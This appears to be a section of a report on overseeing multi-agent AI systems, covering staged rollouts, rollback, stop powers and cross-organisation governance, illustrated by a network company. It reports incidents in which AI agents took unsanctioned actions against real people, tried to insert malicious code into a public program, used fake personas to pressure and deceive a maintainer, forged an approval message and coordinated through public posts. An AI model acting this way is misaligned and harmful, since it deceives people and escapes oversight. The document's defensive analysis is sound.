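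### Releasing a change to a few devices first

Suppose the configuration agent prepares an incorrect settings update for all 500 devices. In a staged release, the update goes first to ten devices (2%), and software compares their alarms, traffic and restarts with those of the other 490 for 15 minutes. If the ten do worse, the software restores their old settings and stops the release. Otherwise, the other 490 get the update.

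The table compares this with an immediate release to all 500. It counts device-minutes (one device running the wrong settings for one minute) and assumes that someone restores the old settings as soon as the error appears:

| Error appears after | Immediate release | Staged release | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 5,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 2 hours | 60,000 | 52,650 | 12% |
| 1 day | 720,000 | 712,650 | 1% |

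Staging prevents nearly all of the harm if the error appears during the 15 minutes, and very little if it appears later.

To compare staging with approval, suppose a wrong update costs $50,000 on all 500 devices, as before, and $1,000 on ten. The wait costs $73.50, which is 15 minutes at $5 a minute for the 98% of devices that have to wait. With 1% of updates wrong, and a share s of the errors appearing in time, the net gain per update is

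1% × s × ($50,000 − $1,000) − $73.50 = $490s − $73.50

Staging therefore pays for itself if at least 15% of errors appear within 15 minutes. Whether it does better than approval depends on how good the reviewer is:

| Reviewer's catch rate | Net gain from approval | Staging gains more if it reveals over |
|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | $16 | 18% of errors |
| 50% | $198 | 55% of errors |
| 90% | $398 | 96% of errors |

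These figures leave out the reviewer's needless refusals and the software's false alarms. A wrong setting that cuts off traffic should show up within minutes, so staging would often work better than a hurried reviewer, though rarely better than an excellent one.

The company can also combine review with staging, since real devices may reveal an error that nobody could see in the request. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong updates leaves $250 of expected harm, and staging is then worth adding if it reveals at least 30% of the remaining errors. An automated checker that catches 89% leaves only $55, so watching the staged update for fifteen minutes would cost more than it could save. Watching for five minutes would cost $24.50 and pay for itself if it revealed at least about 45% of the errors the checker missed.

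The Australian Signals Directorate advises widening an agent's autonomy gradually, which is a different kind of staging. This limits the damage a new agent can do, but not the damage from a bad update from an agent that already has full access, so the company needs both kinds of staging.

### Errors that the first group misses

Some errors take longer than 15 minutes to appear. A setting that slowly fills a router's memory might crash it two days later, and an update released at 2 a.m. will not be exposed to morning traffic until long after the watch has ended. Watching for longer is affordable only if the update can wait. At $5 a minute, two hours of watching costs $588, which is more than the $500 of expected harm. A routine update that loses nothing by waiting can run on the first ten devices for a full day.

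The first group may also be too small or too uniform. If the error affects only an old router model that makes up 5% of the network, ten devices picked at random have about a 40% chance of including one. Fifty devices would have a 93% chance, but a wrong update would then do five times as much harm in the first stage. Choosing the ten so that they include every model avoids that extra harm.

Other changes can't go out in stages. Disabling port 14 affects one port on one router, so it can't be tried on a smaller group first. The partner company will see a change to the shared firewall rule as soon as it takes effect.

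Even a change suited to staged rollout can cause harm through other agents. If the billing and notice agents act on trouble in the first ten devices before the 15-minute watch ends, restoring the settings comes too late to stop the credits and emails. The gateway should hold any action that results from those ten devices until the watch ends. In the spread model, this keeps r at zero during the hold.

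### Cancelling, restoring and stopping

A cancellation period delays an approved action for a fixed time, after which it goes ahead unless someone has cancelled it. If nobody responds, the action therefore proceeds, whereas a well-designed gate would block it. For router changes, ten minutes of waiting costs $50 whether before or after approval, so a cancellation period is about as expensive as the queue. It is better suited to actions that cost nothing to delay. If the billing agent posts its credits at midnight, anyone who discovers the port 14 mistake during the day can cancel them at no cost. Software can cancel actions too. For example, the gateway could hold each outage notice for ten minutes and drop it if the port comes back on.

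A checkpoint is a saved copy of an earlier state, and a rollback restores it. At 24 changes an hour, an error found after two hours has been followed by 48 other changes. Restoring the whole network to its state before the error would undo all 48, nearly all of them good. The company should save each device's settings separately so that it can restore only the devices the error affected.

Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints of the agents' own state during long tasks. In the port 14 case, the router, the shared status file and the agents' memories all need restoring. If only the router is restored, the configuration agent may read that the port is faulty and propose disabling it again. The safest order is to stop the agents, restore all three, and then restart the agents. The joint guidance also recommends keeping earlier versions of an agent to return to when it behaves unpredictably,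 but this does not undo what the agent has already done.

A company should test a rollback before it needs one. Reid and colleagues suggest deliberately introducing faults, such as corrupted outputs or an agent that doesn't respond, and measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers. The network company could do this with ten spare devices and time the restoration.

The last control is the power to intervene. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, take away the agent's tools, roll back staged actions or switch to manual operation. Without these powers, a reviewer could do nothing when an approved action went wrong. The engineer on duty should be able to use them without a manager's permission. Stopping the configuration agent for an hour delays its 24 changes by an average of half an hour each, which costs $3,600. The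 stop is worth that cost if it has more than about a 7% chance of preventing a $50,000 mistake.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had to use this power in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, to measure what the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

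On the morning of 28 July, a security alert showed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI had no live monitoring designed for the test. Noticing the problem took far longer than stopping it, so live monitoring would help an operator in this position much more than a faster stop. AISI said it would introduce such monitoring, and in October AISI (2026) reported extensive work on the security of its tests.

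Stopping an agent also does not remove what it has already put elsewhere. One of AISI's agents posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them, even though AISI had run the agents separately.

Operators also cannot expect an agent to stop itself. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Asking an agent whether its plan is harmless is therefore a poor substitute for a control outside the agent. The joint guidance recommends rules that automatically cut an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Reid and colleagues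 also recommend a time limit on each agent, so that any sub-agent a stop order misses will eventually shut down.

### Where undo ends

The company can send a correction to the 40 customers who have already received outage notices, but it can't recall the notices. A misdirected customer file is worse, because the company can ask the recipient to delete it but can't check that no copies remain. Reid and colleagues add that many agents may recombine leaked data in ways that nobody assessing a single leak would expect. They suggest filtering outgoing content as a last control. Filtering works best on structured fields such as account numbers, since free text can reveal a secret in too many ways for a filter to catch.

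An account credit is easier to reverse than a payment. If the billing agent has put a $25 credit on each of the 40 accounts, the company can remove the credits before the next bill because it controls the accounts. If the agent has sent $25 to each customer's bank, the company has to ask for the $1,000 back, and some customers may have spent the money or may refuse to return it. The billing agent should therefore issue credits by default, and the company should send money only after a cancellation period or a person's approval.

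Changes in another organisation's systems may be easy to reverse technically, but only that organisation can reverse them. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what its agents had left there and to notify the users the agents had contacted.

### Who can stop or reverse an action

Reid and colleagues' three levels of shared governance help an operator work out in advance whose help it would need. The table applies their definitions to stopping and reversing:

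| Level | Who can stop the agents | Who can reverse an action |
|---|---|---|
| Singular: one organisation governs every agent | That organisation | That organisation, within its own systems |
| Federated: several organisations accept shared rules | Each organisation stops its own, plus whatever the rules provide | Each organisation in its own systems, as the rules require |
| Open: no central authority | Each organisation stops its own | Whoever controls the affected system, if willing |

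The five agents in the network example are at the singular level, so one engineer with the right authority could stop them all. Reid and colleagues still count an agent as the company's if a supplier runs it on the company's behalf. The company should check that it can stop such an agent at night without waiting for the supplier's help desk.

The shared firewall rule belongs at the federated level if the company and its partner have agreed on how their agents work together. The company can stop its own agent and restore its own copy of the rule, but the partner has to repair anything that broke on its side. The agreement should name the person to call at each company, set a deadline for responding and state who pays, because these points are much harder to settle during an outage.

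At the open level, the company may not know whom to contact. If a customer's purchasing agent reads a false outage notice and moves an order to a rival, the company can correct the notice but cannot cancel the order. A system can also reach this level without anyone deciding it should. Reid and colleagues warn that as soon as one customer uses an agent to deal with a service built for human customers, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern. The company should therefore assume that another agent may act immediately on any notice it sends.

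Banning an agent also works only where the operator has control. After months of false information, AI Village banned the o3 agent that had invented the mailing list. Reid and colleagues call the ban a genuine remedy, but say it came after the damage and covered only the operator's own platform.

### When the receiving side refuses

In the most serious of AISI's 19 cases, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public program on GitHub, apparently because it mistakenly believed the program was connected to its task, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) excerpts. The agent looked up the program's maintainers and created fake identities to press one of them to accept the code. The attempt ended when that maintainer, who was outside AISI, refused. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

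A maintainer can add a check that the sender's own gate lacks, because the maintainer knows the program, does not depend on the sender's account of the change, and can refuse it even if everyone on the sending side has approved it. AISI's agents worked without anyone approving each step, so in this case the receiving side provided the only human review before the code could reach the program's users.

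But the refusal depended a good deal on luck. Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student looking for projects that might help him get an internship, posted a public warning about the code. The agent denied the charge and used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support itself. Demir began to doubt his judgement, but he checked with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and held firm. The program's creator eventually agreed with him and rejected the code.

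The creator might have refused even without the warning. Still, AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It also stresses that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions, so the case does not show how often agents attempt this or how often maintainers would catch them.

Open-source projects also have a maintainer who accepts or rejects a stranger's code, but most of what the network company's agents send out gets no such review from its recipients. Customers don't usually investigate a credit on their bill, and a purchasing agent may act on an outage notice before any person reads it. An operator should rely on the receiving organisation's review only if that organisation has agreed to do it and the two have tested it with requests known to be bad.

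The network company also receives changes from others, and AISI's case suggests how an attacker might get past the company's review. The agent in that case timed a comment from its second account to look independent, and left the next AI agent a fake automated message that the code was approved and only needed merging. A configuration agent that accepted such a message as an approval would have let the code in. Requiring an engineer's signature on each approval would prevent this.
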